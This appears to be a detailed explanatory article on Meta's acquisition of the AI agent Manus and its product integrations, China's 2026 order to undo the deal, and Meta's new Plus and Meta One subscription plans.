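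Goldman's complaint is one anecdote, but The Keyword's *Manus AI testing shows mixed results in Meta Ads Manager* relayed similar ones from a review by Graphed. Testers liked asking for a report in plain language instead of clicking through filters and exporting spreadsheets, but some found that Manus misread the figures. Graphed blamed Meta for delivering its data in many nested layers without a "semantic layer" that would define each number for the agent. Graphed is a vendor, and it collected other people's reports rather than measuring an error rate, so it's hard to know how common the mistakes were.

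An unrelated example in Loomer's post shows how easily they could happen. An advertiser sees 20 purchases credited to an advert, but has sold only 15 of the advertised product. The data is correct, because Meta counts any purchase that follows from the advert, including purchases of other products. An agent that didn't account for this would overstate sales of the advertised product by a third, and might recommend spending more on an advert that wasn't selling it.

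Reports also differed on who had access. Social Media Today wrote that all Meta advertisers could use Manus through the Tools menu. Graphed described spending thresholds, a focus on sales campaigns, and a ban on categories such as housing, credit and politics. Perhaps everyone could use the menu link, but only some advertisers had a deeper connection to the data. That would also explain why Loomer's experience differed from Goldman's.

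### An agent in Telegram

On February 16, Manus launched an agent that people could use from the messaging app Telegram. The Decoder's *Manus new "Agents" mode arrives on Telegram first despite Meta owning WhatsApp* noted that Telegram competes with WhatsApp. Manus gave no reason for the choice in its launch post. Telegram has long let outside developers build bots, so it may have been the quickest place to start.

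A user connected the two by scanning a QR code in Manus with a phone. The user could then send the agent text, voice messages, photos or documents, and it would carry out the same long tasks as on the website and return the results in the chat. In one of Manus' examples, someone asks by voice for a weekly summary of upcoming meetings, and the agent checks the person's email and sends the summary on schedule. Manus said the agent could read only the messages sent directly to it.

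The agent was open to Manus users on every subscription tier. SiliconANGLE's *Manus launches personal AI agents in Telegram* (2026) compared it with OpenClaw, which was attracting attention for doing similar things but was hard to set up and maintain. It also reported that Manus co-founder Zhang Tao planned to speed up the launch on other messaging apps over the next 30 days, with WhatsApp, LINE, Slack and Discord "coming very soon".

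### Connecting Manus to Meta's business tools

On March 18, Manus released test versions of three "connectors", which linked it to Meta's products in a more useful way. A connector gives Manus permission to use a customer's account on another service. The customer still works in Manus, which fetches the data from Meta.

The connector for Ads Manager could read an advertiser's data but not change anything. A shop owner could ask which of two campaigns had brought in more sales for each dollar spent, and get the answer as a set of slides. Manus also suggested asking the agent to find the advert image that sold best and make 30 new ones based on it. The shop owner would then have to add the new images to a campaign without the connector's help. This restriction made the connector less convenient, but it also prevented the agent from misreading a figure and changing an advertising budget by itself.

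The Instagram connector went further because it could publish posts. A business could upload ten product photographs and have Manus add a small logo to each and post them together with a caption. Manus could also report how many views, comments and saves earlier posts had received. The connector was available to all Manus users, but it worked only with a professional Instagram account, the type meant for creators and businesses.

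The third connector searched Instagram's Creator Marketplace, where businesses find people to promote their products. It covered more than 2 million creators who had agreed to be listed. Manus offered the connector only to verified businesses outside the EU, although the marketplace included creators from France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain.

Meta promoted the connectors with a version of Manus for WhatsApp Business, the WhatsApp app for companies, according to Social Media Today. The same day, TestingCatalog's *Manus AI prepares WhatsApp Business integration for its Agent* (2026) described the WhatsApp connection as unreleased code in Manus' web app, so the launch probably came shortly afterwards. The steps later given on Manus' help page were to open WhatsApp Business, tap a banner suggesting a chat with Manus, and log in to a Manus account. A shopkeeper could then pass on a customer's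 question and have the agent check the calendar, look up prices and draft a reply.

TestingCatalog speculated that people might also speak to Manus through Meta's smart glasses, which can send WhatsApp messages by voice. Nobody had tested this, and it would have required a WhatsApp business account, since Manus said a personal one would not work.

The table lists these uses of Manus, including the one on Telegram, which Meta doesn't own.

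| Where | When | Who could use it | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link in the Ads Manager menu | From February 10 | All advertisers by February 17 | The link was free but led to a paid Manus plan with a 7-day trial |
| Telegram | From February 16 | Manus users on every tier | No separate fee announced |
| Ads Manager connector | From March 18, in stages | Manus users with an advertising account | No separate fee announced |
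| Instagram connector | From March 18 | Manus users with a professional Instagram account | No separate fee announced |
| Creator Marketplace connector | From March 18 | Verified businesses outside the EU | No separate fee announced |
| WhatsApp Business | Promoted in March | Manus users with a WhatsApp Business account | No separate fee announced |

With "no separate fee", users may still have paid for the work, because each of these services required a Manus account and the agent's tasks presumably used credits in the usual way.

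### Manus and the plans for ordinary users

As far as the public record shows, Manus was never part of a paid consumer plan on Instagram, Facebook or WhatsApp. The perks in Instagram's March test mostly concerned Stories. In late May, Meta launched paid plans for all three apps with features such as stickers and app themes, while its AI subscriptions were still in testing, according to *Meta Adds Paid Subscription Tiers Across Facebook, Instagram, and WhatsApp* (Jungco, 2026).

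Those AI subscriptions were the most likely place for an agent, but the AI benefit Meta described for its Core plan was a larger monthly allowance for features such as making and editing images and video. Meta described a similar benefit for the more expensive Premium plan, with a bigger allowance. This was close to what Meta had proposed for Vibes in January.

An individual could still buy a subscription from Manus and use it with some of Meta's apps. For example, someone could convert a personal Instagram account to a professional one and let Manus publish posts. But they would be paying for Manus' own plan, which existed before Meta bought the company.

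Meta had promised in December to bring agents to its consumer products, including Meta AI, but there is no sign that it added Manus to Meta AI either. It had little time to do so, because China ordered it to undo the purchase in April, a month before the first subscriptions launched worldwide.

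## China's review and the order to undo the purchase, January to April 2026

Meta is American, and the company that ran Manus was Singaporean when Meta bought it. China still claimed authority over the sale because a Chinese team had built the first version of Manus in Beijing and had moved abroad only about six months before the deal.

### How Butterfly Effect moved to Singapore

Butterfly Effect was a group of companies. Xiao Hong founded the first, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, in April 2022. Its engineers developed the early version of Manus, and Xiao still owned 28% of the company in early 2025, according to a Chinese disputes lawyer's analysis for the legal directory Chambers. A second Beijing company, under a Hong Kong parent, followed in 2023.

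The group also had companies outside China well before it moved. It registered Butterfly Effect Pte in Singapore in August 2023, and a Cayman Islands parent company owned the whole group, according to *China's Viral AI Agent Startup Manus Relocates to Singapore* (zhangxinyue, 2025). Chinese start-ups often put a Cayman company at the top of the group so that foreign investors can buy shares without investing directly in a Chinese company.

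By 2025, the company had mostly people and control left to move. The three founders went to Singapore in May, according to The Decoder's *The startup behind Manus AI shuts down its entire China team*. By early July, more than 40 core technical employees out of about 120 staff in China had followed, and the company was laying off most of the others. If everyone who moved stayed until December, they made up roughly two fifths of the 105 people Manus employed when Meta bought it.

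The move made commercial sense because Manus depended on American models and wanted American customers, and its investors thought a Chinese registration would get in the way of both. GMT Eight's *Manus Exits China Market Amid $500 Million Valuation* (2025) reported that Manus also deactivated accounts in China and blocked visitors with Chinese internet addresses. Its website still listed a Chinese-language version as "under development" that July.

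But both Beijing companies were still active in April 2026, according to TechNode (2026). Meta had promised that Manus would end its operations in China, so perhaps Manus had not finished closing the two companies. They gave Chinese officials something inside the country to investigate.

### The US Treasury's earlier inquiry

American officials had already looked into Manus out of the opposite concern, that American money would help China develop AI. In May 2025 the US Treasury asked the investment firm Benchmark about the $75 million funding round it had led for Manus, according to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025). Under rules that took effect that January, American investors must tell the Treasury about certain investments in AI and other sensitive technologies in "countries of concern", which include China. Benchmark hadn't reported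 the investment, because its lawyers had advised that the rules didn't apply.

The lawyers gave two reasons. First, Manus didn't train its own models, which made it a "wrapper", a product built around other companies' AI. Second, it wasn't technically Chinese, since its parent company was in the Cayman Islands, its staff worked in several countries, and it kept its data outside China on servers run by Western companies.

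Both reasons had weaknesses. Manus fine-tuned some of the models it used, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, had written that the agent showed "emergent capabilities". Manus also still had a large team in China.

The founders left China the same month. GMT Eight linked the move to the inquiry, but the inquiry was probably not the only cause, because the group had been setting up companies abroad since 2023. Marina Zhang (2026), who studies China at the University of Technology Sydney, called the relocation "not a shield but a lightning rod". Beijing objected to the same steps that had made Manus look less Chinese to Washington.

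### January: the Ministry of Commerce opens a review

On January 8, 2026, ten days after Meta announced the purchase, China's Ministry of Commerce said it would assess the deal with other departments. Its spokesman, He Yadong, named the laws on export controls, technology import and export, and outbound investment, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*. He also reminded companies to follow Chinese rules when they send data abroad or take part in cross-border mergers.

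Each of these laws covers a different part of what Manus had done. The table also includes the security review of foreign investment, which the ministry did not name.

| Law | What it covers | Role in the Manus case |
|---|---|---|
| Export control | Sending sensitive goods and technology abroad, such as items with military uses | Named on January 8, with no public finding |
| Technology import and export | Transferring technology out of China, including technology on an official list of prohibited and restricted exports | Named on January 8, with no public finding |
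| Outbound investment | Chinese investors putting money, shares or other assets into businesses abroad | Named on January 8, with no public finding |
| Cross-border data | Sending personal information or "important data" out of China | Mentioned on January 8, with no public finding |
| Security review of foreign investment | Foreign investors gaining control of Chinese businesses in sensitive fields | Basis of the order of April 27 |

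The review focused at first on technology exports. The *Financial Times* reported that the ministry was asking whether Manus had needed a licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore. In February the *China Bulletin* (2026) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, described the same question. It also cited a Bloomberg report that the investigation was expanding to taxes and currency flows, which Chinese authorities never confirmed.

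A case based on technology exports would have been hard to make from what is publicly known. China's list of controlled technologies includes some AI, such as speech recognition and interfaces for interacting with AI. But according to the Chambers analysis, this entry covers only technology designed specifically for Chinese and the languages of China's minorities. Manus did most of its business in other languages, and it rented its main language model from an American company.

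### March: the founders can't leave

In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned Xiao and Ji to a meeting in Beijing. Both lived in Singapore by then, and Xiao had become a vice president of Meta. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules involving the group's companies in China, according to *Financial Times* reporting quoted by OODA Loop. The officials then told the two men not to leave China, though they could travel within it.

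The restriction may have been less formal than the phrase "exit ban" suggests. The *Wall Street Journal* described it as guidance, according to Chambers, and on April 2 the Ministry of Commerce said it was unaware of the matter. The distinction probably made little practical difference to Xiao and Ji, two of the people Meta most wanted, who were in China while officials decided what to do about the deal.

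The questions at the meeting were also an early sign that China would use its foreign investment rules. The NDRC, which runs the office that reviews foreign investment, had asked about those rules. Most outside observers still expected an export control case.

### April 27: an order of one sentence

The office announced on April 27 that it had prohibited the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and required the parties to cancel the deal. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), the official English version, adds only that the office acted "in accordance with laws and regulations".

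Meta had already completed the purchase, so the order required it to give the company back. The published text contains no reasons and doesn't mention Meta. It also doesn't define the "Manus project", which might mean the Singapore company's shares, the Beijing companies, the software, the team or all of these. The main clue to the order's legal basis is the name of the office that issued it.

The word "project" was probably deliberate. The law firm O'Melveny thought it showed that the NDRC was looking past the legal entities to the Chinese business behind them. An order about the shares of Butterfly Effect Pte would have invited the objection that the company was Singaporean.

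The American government said little, although the order came shortly before President Trump's planned visit to China. Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* suggested that Washington had also been uneasy about the deal, which made it awkward to protest. Investors seemed unconcerned, and Meta's shares rose 0.5% that day, according to Fortune (2026).

### How the security review could cover a Singapore company

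The security review is based on rules that the NDRC and the Ministry of Commerce issued in December 2020. Foreign investors must file for a review before they gain "actual control" of a Chinese business in certain important fields, including information technology and "key technologies". Owning more than half the shares counts as control. A smaller stake also counts if it lets the investor materially influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology.

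In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026), a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, describes three stages of review that last up to 15, 30 and 60 working days, with extensions possible for the last. Officials can approve a deal, attach conditions or prohibit it. If the investor has already bought the company, officials can order a sale of the shares or assets to restore the situation before the purchase, as Caixin Global (2021) explained when the rules took effect. The investor cannot appeal.

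Companies can normally negotiate before a deal is prohibited. The rules allow them to consult the office before filing, and to change or withdraw the deal during the review. The Chambers analysis infers that the order probably followed failed talks. A researcher at an institute under the Ministry of Commerce said on state television that officials had consulted the people involved, but the published order doesn't describe any talks.

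The harder legal problem is that the rules cover investment within China. The research firm Trivium China noted in *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* that the company Meta bought was not technically in Chinese territory. Trivium thought China could respond by pointing to what remained of the group in Beijing, or by arguing that the technology should never have left the country.

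Chinese law gives officials some basis for reviewing the purchase, because it defines foreign investment as investing in China "directly or indirectly". Suppose a start-up in Beijing transfers its software and engineers to its own company in Singapore, and an American firm then buys the Singapore company. On paper, the American firm has bought nothing in China, but it now controls what the Beijing company built. If only the sale counted, any founder could avoid the review by making the transfer early enough. Chinese state media made much the same argument and called the solution "look-through review".

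The order sets no test for how much of a connection to China is enough to look past a company's paperwork, or for how long that connection lasts. Under a loose enough reading, China could claim authority over any company whose founders once wrote code in Beijing.

### Meta's claim that it followed the law

In March, when Kaur (2026) reported on the travel restrictions in *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*, Meta said that the transaction "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry". It repeated both points on the day of the order. It did not say which countries' laws it considered applicable.

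Meta's best argument is territorial. It bought a Singapore company with a Cayman parent and had promised to remove any remaining Chinese ownership. The Chinese rules don't explicitly require a filing in Beijing for a sale between two foreign companies.

But a Chinese lawyer interviewed by an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said that the companies should have filed and clearly had not. That conclusion holds only if the sale counts as foreign investment in China, which is the point in dispute. China's reading is easier to defend because the group kept its Beijing companies. No court will test either reading, because the decision is final and gives no reasons.

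Meta took an avoidable risk. The two sides reportedly agreed the deal in about ten days, and they completed it without approval from Beijing. They could have made that approval a condition of closing, as the Chambers analysis recommends for deals of this kind. China might still have blocked the purchase, but Meta would not have had to undo it.

### China's security case

Chinese officials never published a security case, so the arguments for one come from state media and people close to the government. The lawyer in the CCTV account's commentary listed three risks: a foreign company would gain important technology, the engineers who built it would leave, and sensitive data would leave with them. Zhu (2026), a policy researcher at Zhejiang University writing for the state broadcaster CGTN, argued that AI agents are more sensitive than ordinary software because they log into accounts, run code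 and handle companies' data.

The data argument is the weakest. Manus sold its agent outside China and, according to Semafor's source, kept all its data on servers abroad. Zhou wrote that Manus's systems reportedly depended on large amounts of data connected to China, but gave no details. An agent that can log into people's accounts raises security questions mainly for the countries where its customers live.

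The technology argument is stronger, though commentators in China sometimes overstated it. Zhu credited Manus' growth to Chinese engineers and "local infrastructure", but Manus ran on Anthropic's models and on virtual computers from an outside supplier. Ji had also described many of his team's methods in a public blog post. Meta did get the code, the records of how the agent performed on real tasks, and the team's experience, none of which was public. These have value, but it is hard to show that losing them would endanger China, which has many other AI companies.

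A year earlier, Benchmark's lawyers had argued the opposite, telling the firm that Manus was only a wrapper and so did not advance AI in China, while Chinese commentators called it a key technology. Both descriptions suited the people giving them. Manus had built an unusually good product around other companies' models, and neither country's rules had a clear category for that.

China's most persuasive concern was that if its best teams could build a product at home, move to Singapore and sell to a large American company, others would do the same. Zhou thought officials may have seen the deal as strengthening American technology at China's expense, and the Chambers analysis described the order as partly a way to protect Chinese industry. The concern is a coherent reason to stop the sale, but it is as much about industrial policy as security, and officials in the Chinese system don't have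 to separate the two.

Zhu also argued that other countries do the same, citing American pressure on TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app. The comparison is partly fair, because the United States also looked past a Cayman parent company to the people and technology behind it. However, TikTok had about 170 million American users, while Manus had withdrawn from the Chinese market. TikTok's owner could also challenge the law up to the Supreme Court, which published its reasons for upholding it, whereas Manus's owners could not appeal.

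### Whether moving abroad still protects a start-up

Lawyers quickly concluded that a start-up can't escape Chinese review just by moving to Singapore. Zhou wrote that relocation will not reliably work if the technology, staff or data remain closely tied to China. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) called the order the first publicly confirmed use of the security review to undo a cross-border AI deal, and warned American venture funds about other companies with Chinese origins.

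The order is less unusual outside AI. Sinolytics' *No more middle ground* lists two earlier cases, including the American firm Carlyle's attempt in 2005 to buy into XCMG, a Chinese maker of construction machinery. However, those targets were in China, whereas Manus had left the country.

One case doesn't prove that China could do the same to every start-up, and Manus was an easy target. It had developed its product in Beijing, kept companies registered there, and moved abroad less than a year before the sale. Its founders also travelled to Beijing when officials summoned them. China would have much less leverage over a company whose founders had started abroad and stayed there.

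China also had leverage over Meta. Meta's apps are blocked in China, but Chinese companies use them to advertise to people elsewhere. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, this advertising brought Meta $18 billion in 2024, about 11% of its revenue that year and nine times the reported price of Manus. A buyer with no Chinese customers might have resisted for longer. Manus was independent of Meta again by August.

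The clearest effects were on companies that had not yet left China. The commission's May bulletin reported that Beijing had ordered the AI company MiroMind not to relocate and had given similar warnings to Moonshot and StepFun, two Chinese AI labs that were considering going public. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reported that other start-ups had dropped plans to move abroad for foreign money or partnerships. Chinese state media insisted that AI companies were still free to expand and encouraged them to "go global when ready", Wong reported in *Is China’s Manus block a warning for other AI firms*.

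For investors, the order lowers what a Chinese-founded start-up is worth even if nobody blocks its sale. Take a company that an American buyer would pay $2 billion for, but that would be worth $500 million if the sale fell through. With an even chance of a block, it is worth $1.25 billion to its investors, before counting legal costs and months of delay. (The two prices resemble those for Manus, but the odds are invented.)

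Trivium warned that a harsh approach could backfire on China by persuading founders not to start companies there. But it also saw a risk for Beijing in letting Manus go, because a more important company such as DeepSeek might then have tried the same thing.

### New rules on leaving China

On June 1 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a Regulation on Overseas Investment, which took effect on July 1. *The Chinese State Goes Abroad* (Kam, 2026) dates its adoption to about three months before it took effect, which would be before the April order. The review of Manus had begun in January, so the case may still have influenced the regulation.

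The new regulation covers an earlier step than the security review of foreign investment. That review requires a foreign buyer, so in the Manus case China acted only once Meta was involved. Under the regulation, the government can examine a Chinese investor's transfer of assets abroad if it may affect national security, and can order the investor to stop or to sell. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that "investors" include individuals living in China, such as founders, and might include a foreign founder who spends enough time there.

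One article of the overseas investment rules closely fits what Manus did in 2025. It bars investors from transferring technology that China prohibits from export by sending technical staff abroad, giving guidance across borders or arranging training there. The Financial Express' *China tightens overseas investment rules after blocking Meta-Manus deal* described this as a ban on moving talent abroad in sensitive sectors without approval, but the wording it quotes covers staff only as a means of transferring prohibited technology. An engineer who moves to Singapore to work on technology outside China's export controls would not obviously break it.

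China has also been tightening control over foreign investment in its companies. The law firm Withers reported that the securities regulator was discouraging the offshore parent companies through which many Chinese firms sell shares to foreigners. Three days before the Manus order, Bloomberg reported that China was considering requiring leading AI start-ups to get government approval before accepting American investment, according to Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS*.

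The State Council left the thresholds, triggers and deadlines for reviews under the overseas investment rules to be set later, and how far the rules go in practice depends on them. The government had not yet issued these details when Freshfields, another law firm, analysed the regulation. Freshfields expected officials to follow their approach to Manus and look at where a company developed its technology and how it moved abroad.

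## The first paid plans: Instagram Plus, Facebook Plus and WhatsApp Plus, March to August 2026

In late March 2026, while Chinese officials were still examining Meta's purchase of Manus, Instagram began testing a cheap subscription that did not depend on Manus. It consisted mostly of extras for Stories, the photos and short videos that normally disappear after 24 hours.

### The tests in March and April

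Bloomberg reported the Instagram test on March 30. Subscribers could keep a Story up for an extra day, and they also got the audience lists and anonymous viewing that Alessandro Paluzzi had found in the app's code.

Meta didn't officially name the test countries, but users in Mexico, Japan and the Philippines posted screenshots of the offer. The screenshots showed monthly prices of 39 Mexican pesos, 319 yen and 65 Philippine pesos, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Paid Instagram Subscription in Mexico, Japan, and the Philippines*. BGR's *Instagram Finally Found A Premium Feature You Might Want* converted these to $2.20, $2 and $1.07, and guessed that an American version would cost between $2.99 and $3.99.

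WhatsApp followed in April by testing WhatsApp Plus with some Android users. Pluta's *WhatsApp Plus is coming* described it as a way to personalise the app. Subscribers could pin 20 chats to the top of their list instead of three. Free Press Journal's *WhatsApp Plus Premium Subscription Service Is Coming Soon* reported that they could also choose from 18 colours, 14 app icons and 10 ringtones. WhatsApp then extended the test to iPhones, and WABetaInfo, a site that tracks changes to the app, reported that some users could get a free trial. T3's *WhatsApp Plus subscription service coming* called the features "minor additions".

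Meta also tested a Facebook plan, according to The Star's *Meta to sell AI chatbot subscriptions to offset spending* (2026), which gives no details of the test's location or the plan's features.

None of the features in these tests required a language model. An extra ringtone costs Meta almost nothing no matter how often a subscriber uses it, so the company could charge a dollar a month without worrying about heavy users.

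### The launch on May 27

Naomi Gleit, Meta's head of product, announced the worldwide launch in an Instagram video on May 27. Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus each cost $3.99 a month in the United States, and WhatsApp Plus cost $2.99. The price of Instagram Plus was at the top of BGR's range and the same as Snapchat+, which already showed how often people rewatched a Story.

Prices were much lower in India. Kanchwala (2026) reported in September, in *Meta One Subscription Bundle For Facebook, Instagram & WhatsApp Launched In India*, that Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus cost 99 rupees each (roughly a dollar) and WhatsApp Plus cost 79 rupees. Meta would need about four Indian subscribers to collect as much as it gets from one American.

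Early reports disagreed about when the plans would become available. MacRumors' *Meta Wants You to Pay for Instagram, Facebook, and WhatsApp Now* (2026) reported that they were rolling out that day, while Fox 5 New York's *Meta unveils subscription plans for Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp* reported that the rollout was expected to begin in the coming weeks. Instagram published an announcement about a week later, and its head, Adam Mosseri, told users they could now sign up in their profile settings. 9to5Mac's *Instagram Plus launches on iPhone, here’s every new feature* called the first launch confusing and listed the 11 features in the second.

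| Instagram Plus feature | What the subscriber can do | What it mainly sells |
|---|---|---|
| Story Spotlight | Give a Story priority among friends, once a week | Reach |
| Story Extend | Keep a Story up for 48 hours | Reach |
| Super Hearts | React to a Story with an animated heart | Appearance |
| Multiple Story Audiences | Make unlimited lists of people to share with | Control |
| Story Preview | Watch a Story without appearing in its viewer list | Privacy |
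| Story Rewatch Insights | See how many times people rewatched a Story | Information |
| Search Viewer List | Check whether a particular person watched | Information |
| Custom App Icon | Change the icon on the phone's screen | Appearance |
| Custom Bio Font | Change the lettering of the profile text | Appearance |
| More Profile Pins | Keep up to six posts at the top of the profile | Appearance |
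| Post Directly to Profile | Post without the item appearing in friends' feeds | Control |

Facebook Plus offered most of the same features. WhatsApp Plus kept the ones from its test, including the themes, ringtones, stickers and pinned chats.

Instagram promised that the existing app "isn't changing and will always be free", in a statement quoted by PhilSTAR Tech. This was firmer than Meta's January promise to keep the core of each app free, because it covered the existing Instagram app and not only its core. Meta could still charge for anything it added later.

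### How the plans differed from what Meta had described in January

As Meta had described in January, each app got its own set of paid features and kept a free version. Meta had also said that subscribers would get more use of its AI tools, but the three Plus plans included no AI features. Meta moved those into separate plans that it was only beginning to test. Neither the Plus plans nor the AI plans included Manus.

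Instagram's list of 11 features leaves out one that Paluzzi had found, a way to see who doesn't follow you back. Perhaps Meta worried that it would lead people to unfollow one another. EMARKETER's *Meta’s upcoming Instagram subscription perks could prioritize paid reach* had also mentioned offline downloads of Reels, Instagram's short videos, but those didn't appear at launch either.

### What subscribers were paying for

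Most WhatsApp Plus features change how the app looks. The plan's most practical feature is probably the higher limit on pinned chats, which would help someone keeping up with family, school and several work groups. Instagram Plus also has decorative features, including a custom app icon that other people can see only on the subscriber's phone.

The information about viewers is more useful to people with large audiences. Someone with 4,000 Story viewers needs to search the list by name, while a list of 40 is short enough to scroll through. The rewatch count is a total that doesn't identify anyone, so a bakery might learn that people replayed its video of a new cake 30 times, but not whether they were customers or staff. Social Media Today called the extra figures "probably interesting, but not hugely actionable".

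Reach is the most commercially interesting benefit on the list because Meta also sells it to advertisers. Story Spotlight moves a subscriber's Story to the front of the row that followers see at the top of the app. Social Media Today doubted its value, since Instagram already shows a Story to more people once it gets a strong response. That is a fair objection for popular accounts, but someone whose friends rarely see their Stories might still pay for a better position, at least for an engagement or a farewell party.

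Spotlight also becomes less valuable as more people buy it, because there are only a few places at the front. If 3.5% of Instagram users subscribed, about the share that Snapchat+ had reached in 2025, someone who follows 200 people would follow seven subscribers on average. If each subscriber used Spotlight once a week, that person would get one promoted Story a day. If ten times as many users subscribed, ten Stories a day would compete for the first few places. The weekly limit helps keep this competition down.

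Social Media Today also argued that Instagram probably can't sell anything that greatly improves the app, because that would create a "rich and poor user experience" and alienate the people who don't pay. Meta's advertising business depends on those people. The features therefore have to be attractive enough to sell at $3.99 without making the free app feel second-rate, which helps explain why so many are small.

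### Features that affect people who don't pay

Some of the effects on other people are harmless. WhatsApp's premium stickers can play a full-screen animation that recipients see even if they don't subscribe, according to iThinkDifferent's *WhatsApp Plus subscription adds themes, chat pinning, and more features*. The stickers therefore also advertise the plan.

When Spotlight moves a subscriber's Story forward, it moves other people's Stories back, including those of free users. The people affected may never notice.

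Story Preview is harder to defend because it lets a former partner check on someone every day without appearing in the list of viewers. BGR's headline called it "a little creepy". Instagram's launch post presented it as a way to watch "without the pressure to react", which is reasonable to want when a colleague posts constantly.

The feature presumably doesn't let subscribers watch Stories they couldn't already see, so a private account still limits who can watch. But someone who isn't on the viewer list may now have watched anyway. In its description of the plan, Instagram doesn't mention any way for posters to prevent this.

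Preview also makes another Instagram Plus feature less reliable. Subscribers can search the viewer list to check whether a particular person watched, but if that person also subscribes, they can use Preview to watch without appearing on the list.

Free users keep the same features but learn less from their viewer lists than before, so Instagram's statement that the free app isn't changing is not quite right.

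### The AI plans that Meta was only testing

Gleit also announced tests of four higher-priced plans under a new name, Meta One. Two were for people who used Meta AI heavily, and two were for creators and businesses. Meta gave the prices below in US dollars.

| Plan | Monthly price | Test countries | Main benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta One Plus | $7.99 | Singapore, Guatemala, Bolivia | More AI reasoning, images and video, and the three Plus plans |
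| Meta One Premium | $19.99 | Singapore, Guatemala, Bolivia | The same features with larger AI allowances |
| Meta One Essential | $14.99 | Included Saudi Arabia, Morocco, Thailand and Bangladesh | Verified badge, protection from impersonation, a better page of links |
| Meta One Advanced | $49.99 | Included Saudi Arabia, Morocco, Thailand and Bangladesh | Everything in Essential, plus more reach, analytics, links in posts and human support |

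The AI tests were due to start in June. BGR's *Here's What You Actually Get For Your Money* later described them as under way in the same three countries. Singapore is much richer than Guatemala and Bolivia, so the tests could show how demand varied with income. All three are small, which would have limited the strain on Meta's computing capacity during a shortage.

With the AI plans, Meta charged for the features that cost it the most to run. In "extended reasoning", a model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and Meta pays for each one. Free users could still make images and videos but would eventually reach a limit. Meta told Bloomberg that Premium allowed meaningfully more use than the cheaper plan but declined to specify any of the limits, according to Bloomberg's report, carried by The Star.

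Buyers of Meta's two AI plans knew that one cost two and a half times as much as the other, but not how many more videos it would let them make. Manus customers at least knew how many credits they were buying.

The price of Meta One Plus, the cheaper plan, was oddly low compared with the Plus plans. It cost $7.99 a month and included all three Plus plans and more AI use, while the three bought separately at American prices cost $10.97. Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus alone came to $7.98. Anyone who wanted both could have got WhatsApp Plus and the AI features for one cent more, if Meta had offered Meta One Plus at that price where they lived. Meta had priced AI almost as a free extra for people who used several of its apps, although AI was by far the most expensive part for it to provide.

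The Star reported that Meta's shares rose more than 3% on news of the AI subscriptions. The rise was larger than the subscriptions' likely early revenue would justify.

### Creators, businesses and Meta Verified

The creator and business plans overlapped with Meta Verified, the paid badge Meta had sold since 2023. The Essential plan cost $14.99, the same as Meta Verified in American phone apps, and its main benefits were also a badge and protection from impersonation. Meta still kept selling Meta Verified, and Tolomia (2026) reported in *Meta launches paid tiers for Instagram, Facebook, and WhatsApp* that it would remain available "for now".

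Meta Verified already gave subscribers access to a person when something went wrong, but The Star described this as a benefit of Advanced, at $49.99. If Essential eventually replaced Meta Verified and didn't include human support, some customers might have to pay more than three times as much to keep it.

Advanced also sold wider reach than Story Spotlight. According to *Meta launches Instagram, Facebook, and WhatsApp subscriptions, with more to come* (2026), subscribers would appear higher in search results on Facebook and Instagram, get a bolder "Follow" button on their Reels, and automatically invite people who engaged with their posts to follow them. On its help page, however, Meta offers only the "opportunity" to appear in Facebook's feed and to make a profile easier to find.

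A hairdresser might reasonably pay $600 a year if that put her above three competitors in local searches. If all three then subscribed too, she would lose that advantage, and the four would together be paying Meta $2,400 a year. The links are different because a shop that can send people straight from an Instagram post to its website benefits even if its competitors can do the same. Meta later limited Advanced subscribers to links in four Instagram posts a month.

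Gleit said Meta One would "eventually" bring the subscriptions together in one place. In May they were still separate, and their names were confusing. Instagram Plus was a plan for one app, while Meta One Plus was an AI plan that included Instagram Plus. Meta later renamed the AI plan Core.

Meta planned to run at least some of the Meta One tests outside the EU, according to Digital Watch's *Meta turns to subscriptions amid growing AI infrastructure costs*.

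### Two mistaken claims about adverts and Manus

The day after the launch, *Meta Introduces Meta One Subscription Service for Ad-Free Experience* (Miller, 2026) reported that Meta One removed adverts from Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, and that the premium plan included features from Manus. Both claims appear to be wrong.

The detailed reports of Gleit's announcement list no such benefits. Meta's help pages for Core and Premium, written after the May announcement, list the three Plus plans and more AI use, but don't mention advert removal or Manus. Instagram's page about Instagram Plus doesn't mention adverts either, and PhoneArena saw no sign that any of the Plus plans would remove them. Meta warns that benefits may vary between countries, but removing adverts would be the best reason to subscribe, so Meta would probably have listed it if any plan included it.

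Miller's article also gets Meta's revenue wrong, which makes it less reliable. It reports $1.29 billion of non-advertising revenue and more than $55 billion of total sales for the first quarter of 2024. Both figures are from the first quarter of 2026, and the larger one is advertising revenue alone.

The claim about adverts may come from confusing the Plus plans with the ad-free subscription Meta sells in Europe. Instagram tells subscribers to the ad-free plan that they won't see adverts and that Meta won't use their information for advertising. Holguin explained in *Meta launches ad-free paid subscription for Facebook and Instagram in the UK* that the British version covers both apps for £2.99 or £3.99 a month, with an extra charge for each additional account. These prices are similar to those of the Plus plans, which makes the two easy to mix up.

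The mistake could matter to someone who buys Meta One for privacy. Miller suggested that Meta would use free users' chatbot conversations to target adverts while subscribers had an ad-free app. In its descriptions of Core and Premium, Meta does not promise to stop showing subscribers adverts or using their data for advertising.

The claim that Premium included Manus had a better basis, since Meta had said in January that it would use Manus in its subscriptions. But China had ordered Meta to undo the purchase a month before the launch. Helen Ma, Meta's head of subscriptions, told Bloomberg in an interview carried by The Star that the company hoped to sell access to AI agents alongside these plans in the future, which suggests that Premium did not yet include Manus.

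### July and August

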